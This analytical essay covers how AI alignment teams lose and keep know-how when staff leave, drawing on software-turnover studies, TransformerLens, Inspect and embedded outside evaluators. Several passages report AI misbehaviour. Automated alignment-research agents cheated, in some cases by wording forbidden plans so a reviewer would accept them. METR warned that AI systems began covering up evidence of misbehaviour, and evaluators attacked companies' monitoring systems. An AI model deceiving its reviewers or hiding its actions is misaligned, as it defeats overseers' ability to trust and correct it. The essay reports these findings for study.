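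In 52% of the recoveries, everyone who took over had contributed before the main developers left. In another 41%, they were all newcomers with no earlier contributions. The newcomers' success is evidence against a strict reading of Naur, although they may have used the software for years, read its public discussions or written to the original developers. About half of the new maintainers who gave their reasons said they were using the project themselves.

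Some of the main developers who appear to have left may return. *Myth* (2024), a paper on the loss of core developers, describes an earlier study of 18 projects in which developers who had abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of coming back.

A company can pay someone to take over an internal tool, while the volunteers on these projects can't rely on having a paid successor. But nobody outside the company can volunteer to maintain the tool, and once its author leaves, a small team may have no one who has ever changed the code.

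### Abandoned files

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (2016), Rigby, Zhou and colleagues measured how much code in Chrome and a project at Avaya lost its authors in each three-month period. They counted a file as abandoned once people who had left were the last to edit at least 90% of its lines.

*Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* (Nassif and Robillard, 2017) repeated the study on eight open-source projects, including Chromium, the public code behind Chrome. The table compares the average quarter with the worst 5% of quarters for some of the projects.

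| Project | Files abandoned in an average quarter | Average for the worst 5% of quarters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avaya (Rigby and colleagues) | 209 | 797 | 3.8 |
| Chrome (Rigby and colleagues) | 194 | 709 | 3.7 |
| Chromium (Nassif and Robillard) | 268 | 700 | 2.6 |
| Linux | 297 | 1,218 | 4.1 |
| Kodi, a media player | 134 | 1,069 | 8.0 |
| Apereo CAS, a login service | 9 | 103 | 11.4 |

A project loses little knowledge in most quarters, but in a few it loses many times the average, so a manager who plans for the average will be unprepared for the worst quarters. The exact ratios are weakly supported because the Avaya data covered only eight quarters and the original Chrome data 17. The "worst 5%" is therefore less than one quarter in each case and comes from a curve fitted to the data.

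Both studies also simulated the departure of the same number of developers, chosen at random. Except in Linux, the simulated losses were generally larger than the real ones, perhaps because the people with the most invested in a project are less likely to leave.

Most of the people who took over abandoned files were experienced. Wilson's (2021) review of the 2016 study reports that 81% of them at Avaya had been there for at least a year, compared with 54% at Chrome. In seven of Nassif and Robillard's eight projects, however, at least a quarter of abandoned files were still in the codebase and still abandoned two years later, and in five, more than half were.

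If an abandoned file works and nobody has to change it, its author's departure does no harm. The measure also leaves out people who understand code they have only reviewed, and it counts authors even if they have forgotten what they wrote. A developer of the Clojure programming language told Avelino's group that people who return to their own code after long enough have to read it almost as a stranger would.

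### Garcon and TransformerLens

Interpretability researchers need special tools because ordinary software for running a language model shows only its output. In 2021 Anthropic published a description of Garcon, its internal tool for studying models of almost any size, but did not release the code. A researcher could open a model from a notebook, record the values computed at chosen points inside it, and alter them to see how the output changed.

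Neel Nanda used Garcon while he worked on Anthropic's interpretability team. He explains in the TransformerLens documentation that after leaving, he tried to do independent research and became extremely frustrated with the public tools. There was plenty of good software for using and training models, but very little for studying their internals. He wrote TransformerLens, a free library first called EasyTransformer, to fill this gap and to help people without a large company's infrastructure enter the field.

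Nanda writes that Garcon heavily inspired the library's core features. He credits Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah, who built Garcon, with showing him how much good infrastructure speeds up exploratory research. So he took with him an idea of what such a tool should do. For example, it should mark every interesting point inside a model so that a researcher can read or alter the numbers there with a line or two of code. He also knew from experience that researchers try more ideas when they see each result within seconds.

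He had to rebuild everything else. He could not use Garcon's code or Anthropic's models, so he worked with public models such as GPT-2. Their developers had arranged and named the parts differently, so he wrote code to convert the models to a single form. Garcon also had to handle models too large for one processor, while most early users of TransformerLens studied models small enough for one.

Naur would probably have approved, because Nanda had much of the theory without the text and solved the problem afresh. Anthropic lost little, since it still had the tool and the people who built it, and the rest of the field gained a tool that many newcomers have since learned on. This outcome depended on Anthropic having published a description of Garcon, which let Nanda openly acknowledge where his ideas came from. Someone who leaves a company that has published nothing about its tools would have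 to be more careful.

Nanda has since gone on to Google DeepMind, and Bryce Meyer now maintains TransformerLens. Newer versions can use models in the form that Hugging Face distributes, without first converting them to Nanda's own version. A maintainer can't safely replace such a central part of the design without knowing what it was for, so by Naur's definition the program is still alive.

### Two tools that were public from the start

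Publishing a tool does not guarantee that anyone will maintain it. In 2018, while he was at Google, Olah and colleagues released Lucid, which produces images that show what individual parts of a vision model respond to. His later team at OpenAI used it to make Microscope, a public collection of such images. Olah then left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, where his team turned to language models.

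Lucid depends on the first version of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, and Lucid's maintainers never adapted it to the second. In their instructions, they told users of Google's online notebooks to switch back to the first version, but Google removed that option in 2022. They also warn that Lucid is research code and that they are volunteers who can't offer much support. Another programmer, Lim Swee Kiat, rewrote its main functions for PyTorch, the library most researchers now use, under the name Lucent.

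Lucid's authors still knew how it worked, but they had moved to other employers and other questions, and no one was employed to maintain it after they left. Because the code was public, someone outside the original team could save the part that people still wanted. If Lucid had been an internal tool, only the remaining staff at OpenAI or Google could have done so.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built the evaluation framework Inspect for other people to use. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released it in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect combines a set of test questions or tasks, a procedure for having a model attempt them and a rule for scoring the attempts. Researchers can replace one of these without rewriting the others.

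Inspect was in active use and development in 2026. It has more than 100 ready-made evaluations, many of them from outside contributors, and the institute now develops it with Meridian Labs. In January 2026 METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, switched from its own tool, Vivaria, to Inspect for measuring how long a task AI models can complete.

A team that uses a shared framework can hire people who already know it. If an engineer leaves METR, their successor may have learned Inspect elsewhere, which would hardly have been possible with Vivaria. But many people who can write an evaluation in Inspect could not repair its core, and the GitHub studies found that even very popular projects often depend on one or two developers. A shared framework also may not make a team's own evaluations any easier for a newcomer to understand.

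### What the code leaves out

Finished software reflects its developers' decisions but does not record how they reached them. *tl;dr* (Kang and Shaw, 2024) lists what is usually missing: the alternatives the developers considered, how they weighed them, and why they chose as they did. This reasoning is often undocumented and difficult to recover from the code.

In the truck factor method, for example, a developer needs more than 75% of the highest score to count as an author. The program contains this threshold but not the reason for it, which Avelino and colleagues explain in their paper. They inspected 120 files from six projects, found that scores below 50% gave doubtful results, and chose 75% because it agreed better with a separate record of who had last edited each line. Someone with only the code could keep the number or guess a new one, but wouldn't know that it suits those projects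 or how to check it on others.

Alignment teams set thresholds, such as how suspicious a transcript must look before a monitoring program sends it to a person. The right threshold depends on the model, how many transcripts people can read and how bad it would be to miss a harmful one. If the engineer who chose the threshold leaves without explaining why, the team may keep using it with a new model for which it is far too high.

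Tests can be just as puzzling. Suppose a team that trains summarization models has an automated test that fails whenever the padding token is the same as the end-of-text token. Its author wrote it after training a model that never stopped generating text. A new engineer switches to another model, sees the test fail, finds that the training program still runs, and deletes the test as outdated. The team won't learn why the test existed until another model fails to stop, and may not learn it then.

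A version history shows when someone fixed a bug and which lines they changed. It seldom shows which graphs and conclusions came from the faulty version, because researchers often produce those in notebooks that nobody keeps. The person who found the bug may remember that it affected two of the team's papers but not a third. After that person leaves, a colleague who wants to build on one of the affected papers may never learn about the bug.

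Fixing a bug can also cause errors elsewhere. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells an engineer's account of software that measures wafers, the thin discs used to make computer chips. Other teams had come to rely on data he had meant only for internal use. Some had noticed a bug and corrected for it in their own programs, so when he fixed it, their results became wrong in the other direction. Similarly, an alignment researcher might have lowered a threshold to compensate for a scoring program that marked too harshly, and whoever later repairs that program needs to know about the change.

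Good comments and documentation can preserve much of this. When Avelino's group asked developers what would soften the loss of a main author, documentation was the most common answer, with 36 mentions, compared with 15 for an active community and 10 for automatic tests. Homebrew-Cask, an extension of Homebrew, had already lost its main author, but its developers said the project was not in trouble. They credited thorough documentation, but also people who were ready to explain the rules to newcomers.

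### When AI writes the code

Naur assumed that programmers acquire the theory of a program by writing it, but Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026. The figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't show how much of the alignment teams' code Claude wrote. It also doesn't show how closely people read the code.

The person who asked for the code may still have a theory of it. An engineer who decides what a tool should do, rejects two of Claude's designs and questions the third has done much of what Naur meant by programming, while one who describes a problem and accepts the result once the tests pass has done very little of it. The version history may credit the engineer with every line in both cases, so truck factors calculated from it could count people as experts on code they have never studied. *The Impact of Generative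 AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines this problem.

Claude arguably also has the theory, at least while it is working. It can explain the code and suggest changes to it, which is most of what Ryle's definition requires. But its reasons for a choice can disappear at the end of a session unless somebody saves them, and a later session or a newer model then has to work them out again from the files. An AI agent can read 200,000 lines far faster than a person can, so both this kind of revival and Naur's preferred course, starting afresh, take much less effort than they did in 1985.

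AI's ability to recover a design is less certain. Shaw describes several papers from a 2026 conference on software architecture in which researchers used AI to reconstruct the design of existing programs. The AI largely identified each program's parts and their dependencies, but missed most of the abstractions that had led the designers to that structure. This resembles the difference between Naur's two groups, one of which could see the compiler's structure without understanding what that structure was for. Models are improving quickly and may get better at this, but they can't recover a reason that left no trace in the code, the version history or the team's messages.

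A model may then supply a reason of its own. Chua and Ajila (2026), in *Knowledge Lever Risk Management for Software Engineering*, accept that AI can partly reconstruct lost design decisions, but warn that it also produces plausible false explanations, which then enter a team's documentation and look authoritative. A team that knows it has forgotten why a threshold is 0.8 will be careful with it, but may not be if it has a confident, invented explanation. Chua and Ajila also expect developers' own understanding to decline as they delegate more. They support their proposals for managing these risks with a simulation, not measurements of real teams.

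An experiment at Anthropic measured what people learn. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Each engineer had to write two short programs with Trio. Shen and Tamkin randomly chose who could use an AI assistant that could produce correct code for the whole task. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

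The engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average, and those without it 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The group without AI had run into more errors while working and had to resolve them, which may be how they learned to find them. Those with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, partly because some of them spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant. The time difference was not statistically significant.

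Scores seemed to depend on how the engineers used the assistant. Those who had it write or debug everything generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it produced, scored 65% or more. Each subgroup had only two to seven members. The engineers also chose how to use the assistant, so those who learned more may simply have been more curious or more able.

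The trial tested people on an unfamiliar library within about an hour of first seeing it, and they used a chat assistant rather than an agent that writes whole programs. It doesn't measure how well an experienced engineer understands a system after directing Claude on it for a year. Still, Anthropic had little commercial reason to want this result, and the result fits Naur's view that programmers gain their understanding by doing the work. It is a particular concern for alignment tools because the group with AI was weakest at finding errors, the skill a person most needs when checking an AI's code.

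### Running a tool without understanding it

Teams have a fuller written record of their tools than of any other expertise, because the code is a complete record of what a tool does. They write down much less about why the tool works that way. A sentence or two would often be enough to explain a threshold or a test, but the author has to realize that someone will need the explanation.

Usually, few people understand a tool well enough to change it. In Avelino and colleagues' larger study, more than half of the projects had a truck factor of one, even though they were popular and public, and an internal tool has far fewer potential contributors. A second person who understands the tool would reduce the risk considerably, as in the worked example of departures above. If AI writes the code, there could be no one who understands the tool, even while the engineer who commissioned it is still on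 the team.

When a tool's author leaves, their understanding of the code goes with them, so the old employer can still run the program but perhaps not safely change it. The new employer gains someone who can build a similar tool faster and probably better, as Nanda did.

The old team notices at once if the tool crashes. It may take months to notice that nobody can adapt the tool to a new kind of model, because the question doesn't come up until there is one. If the tool keeps running but gives slightly wrong numbers, the team may never notice, and will keep using those numbers to judge whether its models are safe.

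## What keeps know-how in a team, and what it costs

A team can keep know-how by writing it down, teaching it to more people, building it into routines or staying in touch with people who have left. Each method takes time that researchers could spend on experiments. Much of the evidence comes from shops, classrooms and software projects, and it shows more clearly that these methods help than how much they help.

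### Written records

The simplest record is a research log, in which a researcher notes what they ran, what they expected and what happened. Writing it for ten minutes a day takes about 37 hours over 220 working days, or roughly one working week a year. A log can only record what the researcher notices, but it preserves settings and failed runs well if they write it on the day. If they fill it in at the end of the month, they will probably leave out the failed runs.

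Software engineers also write decision records, short notes that state a choice, the alternatives they considered and their reasons. An alignment team could write one whenever it sets a threshold for a monitoring program. If each takes half an hour, writing two a month takes a researcher 12 hours a year, plus time for updates. Chua and Ajila warn that such records can stop matching the software they describe. They suggest that a team first ask how many people could maintain each part of its software and how many of its decisions have a recorded reason. It can then start with the parts that matter most and are most at risk.

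In a simulation by Chua and Ajila, their full set of methods, which includes decision records and pair programming, raised a project's "knowledge capital" by 63.8%. That measure gives expertise a weight of 40%, documents and code 35%, and outside relationships 25%. Chua and Ajila chose those weights for illustration, so a manager can learn little from the result about a real team. Sune and Fernandez's study of university courses is better evidence. It found that courses with full written materials were disrupted less when a lecturer left.

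Records of failure can be useful in ways nobody planned. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on failed attempts to make chemical compounds, which chemists had recorded but never published. The model then chose conditions for new compounds more successfully than experienced chemists did. However, chemists record quantities and temperatures in a fairly standard form, and alignment researchers have no equivalent for recording judgments such as "the run looked wrong, so we stopped".

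An exit interview takes only an hour or two. It suits knowledge that the person leaving could easily explain but has never been asked about, such as which published result they now doubt or whom they ask about the labelling data. The interviewer may not know what to ask, though a successor who has already tried to reproduce one of that person's results will ask much better questions. Interviews also depend on an orderly departure, which the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 did not have.

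### Working beside a successor

A successor who works beside a departing colleague for a few weeks can learn things that neither would think to write down, as physicists did when they visited laboratories with working lasers or sapphire apparatus. The successor should do the work while the colleague watches, because someone who only hears an explanation may not notice what they don't understand. For example, the successor might rerun an old experiment from the beginning and judge which results are trustworthy before the colleague comments.

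A month of overlap takes up about a month of one researcher's time for each departure, since two people are doing one job. It is also only a small part of the three semesters or more that the lecturers in Sune and Fernandez's study thought a newcomer needs.

The larger difficulty is timing, because a team often cannot hire a replacement before someone leaves. The only available successor is then a colleague who already has other work. That colleague will learn more if they start before anyone resigns.

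### Two holders for each skill

In the worked example of departures, adding a second person with a skill reduced the risk of losing it more than adding any later person did. Chua and Ajila recommend having at least three developers who can operate each critical part of a system. To get there, they would rotate people through pair programming, in which two programmers work on the same code at one screen.

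In a 1999 experiment at the University of Utah, students programming in pairs used about 15% more working hours than individuals and wrote programs with fewer defects. Jo Hannay and colleagues combined a larger set of experiments in 2009 and found less favourable results. Pairs finished simple tasks sooner but did them less well, and they produced better solutions to complex tasks only with considerably more total effort. These studies did not test what one partner could still do after the other had left.

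A second person could run the training pipeline alone for two days each quarter instead of sharing all of the work. This would also keep their skill from fading. At eight days a year per skill, ten skills would take 80 days, more than a third of one person's working year, so a small team has to choose which skills to maintain this way.

Researchers may also have reasons to remain the only person who knows how to do something. Chua and Ajila observe that companies praise the one developer who can repair a system at 3 a.m., which rewards that person for not teaching anyone else. They propose that performance reviews give credit for mentoring and writing decision records. An alignment team that judges people mainly by their papers has a similar problem, because teaching a colleague to debug an evaluation seldom earns authorship.

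### Stable routines

In Rekha Rao and Linda Argote's 2006 laboratory experiment, clear roles and set routines helped only the groups that lost members. One likely reason is that a newcomer to a structured group can take over a defined job without having to work out how the whole group operates. The result suggests why teams neglect routines, since a team that loses no one would see no benefit from them.

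Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman found a similar pattern in shops in a 2008 study, using 48 months of data from the American stores of a large retail chain. On average, higher turnover went with lower profit margins and worse customer service. The damage was concentrated in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from the chain's standard procedures, and higher turnover did not harm performance where managers insisted on them. Managers who enforce procedures may also be better at other parts of the job, so the procedures may not explain the whole difference.

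Ton and Huckman limited their advice to work that consists of repeating known tasks. Exploratory research is mostly not repetitive, but many of the tasks in an experiment are. A team can set standard steps for launching a training run, checking the data, repeating the run from several starting points and reading a sample of the outputs. It can also require members to write down a prediction first. A newcomer who follows these steps will avoid many of the errors an experienced colleague would have caught, even without knowing why each step is there.

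Choosing which question to study is much harder to make routine, and trying to do so can limit what a team learns. James March showed in a 1991 simulation that organizations could end up knowing less when newcomers adopted the prevailing beliefs too quickly, because the organization then had little chance to learn from the newcomers. Some turnover increased the organization's knowledge in his model. A team would therefore do well to standardize its checks while leaving newcomers free to disagree about what is worth studying. It should also retest the checks when it moves to a new generation of models, or people will keep following steps that no longer help.

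### Rehiring and consulting former staff

A team that has lost someone's know-how can sometimes rehire the person. In a 2021 study, JR Keller and colleagues compared rehired employees with new recruits at a large American healthcare organization. The rehired employees performed better, particularly in jobs that required a lot of coordination with colleagues. That fits the research on transactive memory, since a returning employee already knows whom to ask. This advantage may matter to an alignment team that depends on other departments for computing power and access to models.

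Rehiring works best soon after a departure, as when Aleksander Madry returned to OpenAI within months. It also depends on the person wanting to come back, and it doesn't make up for the time their project stalled while they were away.

Consulting a former colleague is cheaper. A half-hour call may recover a forgotten setting or explain a test that nobody understands. It helps much less with experimental judgement, because the former colleague would need to see the new model's outputs, which the company may not be allowed or willing to show them. Confidentiality terms may also rule out the call altogether.

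### Outside evaluators as additional holders

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside researchers work inside the company to assess its safety practices. The purpose was oversight, but the researchers also learn how the company tests and monitors its models, and they will not leave when its own staff do.

Anthropic's agreement with METR goes furthest. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The main exception is model architectures, which Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal carry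 a high risk of leaking.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes OpenAI's first pilot, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks. On 16 November OpenAI announced a larger programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the team's plan to examine whether models try to subvert the people who control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's alignment evaluations.

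| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI, METR and Redwood | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 22 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| People | Six | Two | Six |
| Time | Continuing | 21 July to 11 August | Four months |
| Access | Much like that of internal risk teams, without model architectures | Code, documents and some technical staff; evaluators had an escort and left their devices on site | Selected models, data, records and staff |
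| Publication | No prior approval; METR may describe what Anthropic redacts | A broad summary; the evaluators could not disclose redactions on their own | Two reports; Apollo may explain its limits and the effect of redactions |

The terms of the OpenAI programme determine how much outsiders can learn. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI says assessors may see source code, training data and documentation and talk to the researchers responsible. But Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to staff and that none can read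 the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Those restrictions matter even more for retention than for oversight. Source code records the choices a team made, but the reasons for them are often in chat messages and people's heads. An assessor who can read only the code will have much the same difficulty as a new employee whose predecessor has left.

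Time is another limit, because few people could learn to run another organization's alignment evaluations unaided in six weeks. METR's staff at Anthropic have a better chance. METR has also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems, in a test it published in March 2026, and three weeks attacking OpenAI's that summer. Few employees of either company could have experience attacking both.

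Anthropic still cannot treat METR as a backup for its own team. METR's staff assess risks, and they would be less independent judges of a system they had helped maintain. They may also be unable to explain why a model's reasoning has become harder to monitor if they don't know its architecture. Evaluators also change jobs. Ryan Greenblatt, who advocated keeping models' reasoning visible, moved from Redwood to METR within months of working on the Hugging Face investigation.

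### AI agents as keepers of know-how

An AI agent can leave a record of every command it runs, including the ones that fail. People rarely document their work so fully, and the organization running the agent can search the transcripts years later. The number of transcripts is growing fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organization now logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, and that in June 2026 the agents were still doing less work than the people.

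A second kind of record comes from AI assistants that remember their conversations with employees. *Hivemind* proposes software that lets one person's assistant ask another's for relevant experience. Someone stuck on a problem could learn how a colleague solved it three months earlier, without interrupting the colleague. *Hivemind* acknowledges that these memories contain only "residues" of tacit knowledge, the parts that come up while people work with an assistant. The memories can approximate knowledge that someone could state but hasn't (relational knowledge), but not bodily skill or a community's shared practices.

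Chip designers Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Academia x Industry*, they argue that teammates used to absorb part of an engineer's know-how through code reviews, mentoring and debugging sessions, and that they absorb less when agents take over that work. When the engineer leaves, anything nobody has recorded in a form agents can use disappears at once, and better models cannot recover it. This is too strong as a general rule, because people can sometimes rediscover lost know-how by experiment, as the Fogbank engineers did. But delegating this work to agents does mean that less know-how gets passed on, and a company won't see the loss while its experienced people are still there.

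Lee and colleagues also argue that people cannot judge an AI's design decisions if they have never struggled with such decisions themselves. They offer no data, but the trial in which engineers learned less about a programming library when they used an AI assistant gives the claim some support. Chua and Ajila would reserve some hours for work without AI. A team that did this would finish some projects later, and it would have to decide how much delay to accept so that its members can still recognize a bad result.

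The best way to test these records would be to give newcomers a project whose owner had left. Half could search the owner's agent transcripts, and the other half would have only the code and ordinary documents. Researchers could compare how long each group took to reproduce a known result and how many of the owner's abandoned ideas it retried. The *Hivemind* paper leaves measuring the benefit of its own system to future work. It also mentions a shared memory for coding agents that one company has given to selected teams, but nobody had yet evaluated its usefulness.

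### What Anthropic's automated researchers left behind

Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers is informative about written records because the agents had almost nothing else to rely on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each type of alignment failure for up to 48 hours. Each new attempt began in a fresh session, so the agent knew what it had tried before only from a memory file, and what the others had tried only from a shared forum that contained their results and code.

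It was as if the team replaced every member after every experiment. Even so, scores rose steadily for all ten failures, so the records must have been good enough for the next session to build on. The comparison with people is imperfect because each newcomer was the same model as its predecessor, with the same training and habits, and would probably read a note as the writer had meant it. The agents could also see at once from their score whether a change had helped.

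The agents had to record their reasons as well as their actions. Before training a model, an agent wrote a short paper on the method's motivation, related work, data and settings. The system froze this paper before anyone knew the result, so the agent could not invent a better rationale afterwards. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the paper omitted a detail needed to reproduce it. Few people would write so much before a half-hour experiment, but an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so the extra writing adds little expense.

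Chen and colleagues also tested agents with some of the records removed. On sycophancy, agents without the forum closed 17.1% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 23.3% for agents that had it. Without the initial literature review, the figure fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was run only once. The two results for agents with all their records, 23.3% and 29.4%, differ by about six points, as much as the forum's apparent effect, so chance may explain part of that effect.

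The agents' best methods beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a test the agents had never seen, and largely kept their effect on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap on average, while Anthropic reports that proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, who had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Agents did no better when they started from a person's idea than when they chose their own direction.

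It is less clear how much of the resulting archive people can use. Anthropic has released the software and benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues suggest that people refine the promising methods, but their main results measure how well the methods worked, not whether another researcher could take one over. The 1,601 methods also contain far fewer distinct ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods were versions of one published technique. Methods became more complicated as a run went on, but the more complicated methods from a given stage were not clearly better than the simpler ones. Someone who inherited a late method would have to find out which parts were necessary.

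One result looks easier to reuse. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples, few enough for a person to read, that closed 65% of the gap. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. Both scores cover only the ten failures measured in the experiment, so the examples can't replace the full training.

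An agent's stated reasons may also not be its real ones. In eight of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, the agent had tried to describe a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would accept it. The short paper alone would have misled a later reader, but the full transcript showed the agent's intention, so a team should keep both. Even transcripts may become less reliable. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure.

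These agents worked only on failures that people already knew how to measure. People had read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. New or very rare failures have no benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to improve against. Someone still has to notice that a model's behaviour is slightly off, and a complete archive of past experiments may not help them.

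### Keeping knowledge and keeping secrets

Each additional holder makes the team less likely to lose the knowledge but more likely to leak it. We can compare the two risks by extending the worked example of departures, keeping its two-year period, 25% yearly chance of leaving and 10% chance of a group departure. If each holder also has an independent 2% chance of leaking the knowledge during those two years, the chance of at least one leak among n holders is 1 − 0.98^n.

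| Holders | Chance of losing them all | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 2% |
| 2 | 27% | 4% |
| 3 | 18% | 6% |
| 5 | 11% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |

If a leak and a loss would be equally bad, the team does best with four or five holders. If a leak would be ten times worse, it does best with two, and if it would be fifty times worse, with one. The 2% is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it much. Each added holder slightly raises the risk of a leak, but the second greatly reduces the risk of loss, while the tenth barely reduces it.

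AI companies keep secrets for commercial reasons and worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Outside organizations must also maintain their own security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Safety is also an argument for secrecy, because rivals who learn that a dangerous design works may copy it. In September, a news site reported that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called the report confused but worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

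Secrecy also makes safety work harder. Von Arx points out that employees can tell outside researchers what those researchers are missing. Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. People who don't know what they may share will probably share less than the rules permit, including with colleagues in other departments.

Security habits can destroy records. Korbak and Balesni had used disappearing messages on Signal, which Korbak described as standard security practice in Silicon Valley. Such messages protect a conversation from someone who later steals a phone, but they also delete reasoning that a successor might need. A central archive could preserve that reasoning, but *Hivemind* suggests that people may contribute less to one when their employer can see everything they write. It presents this as a hypothesis and cites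 mixed evidence on monitoring.

A team can reduce the conflict by separating know-how from secrets. Skills such as checking a training run, reading a sample of outputs or recognizing a broken evaluation are seldom confidential, so the team can teach them to everyone and often publish them. The architecture of an unreleased model needs much tighter control. It may be enough for two well-chosen people in different groups to know it, with a written record that a third person can open if both leave.
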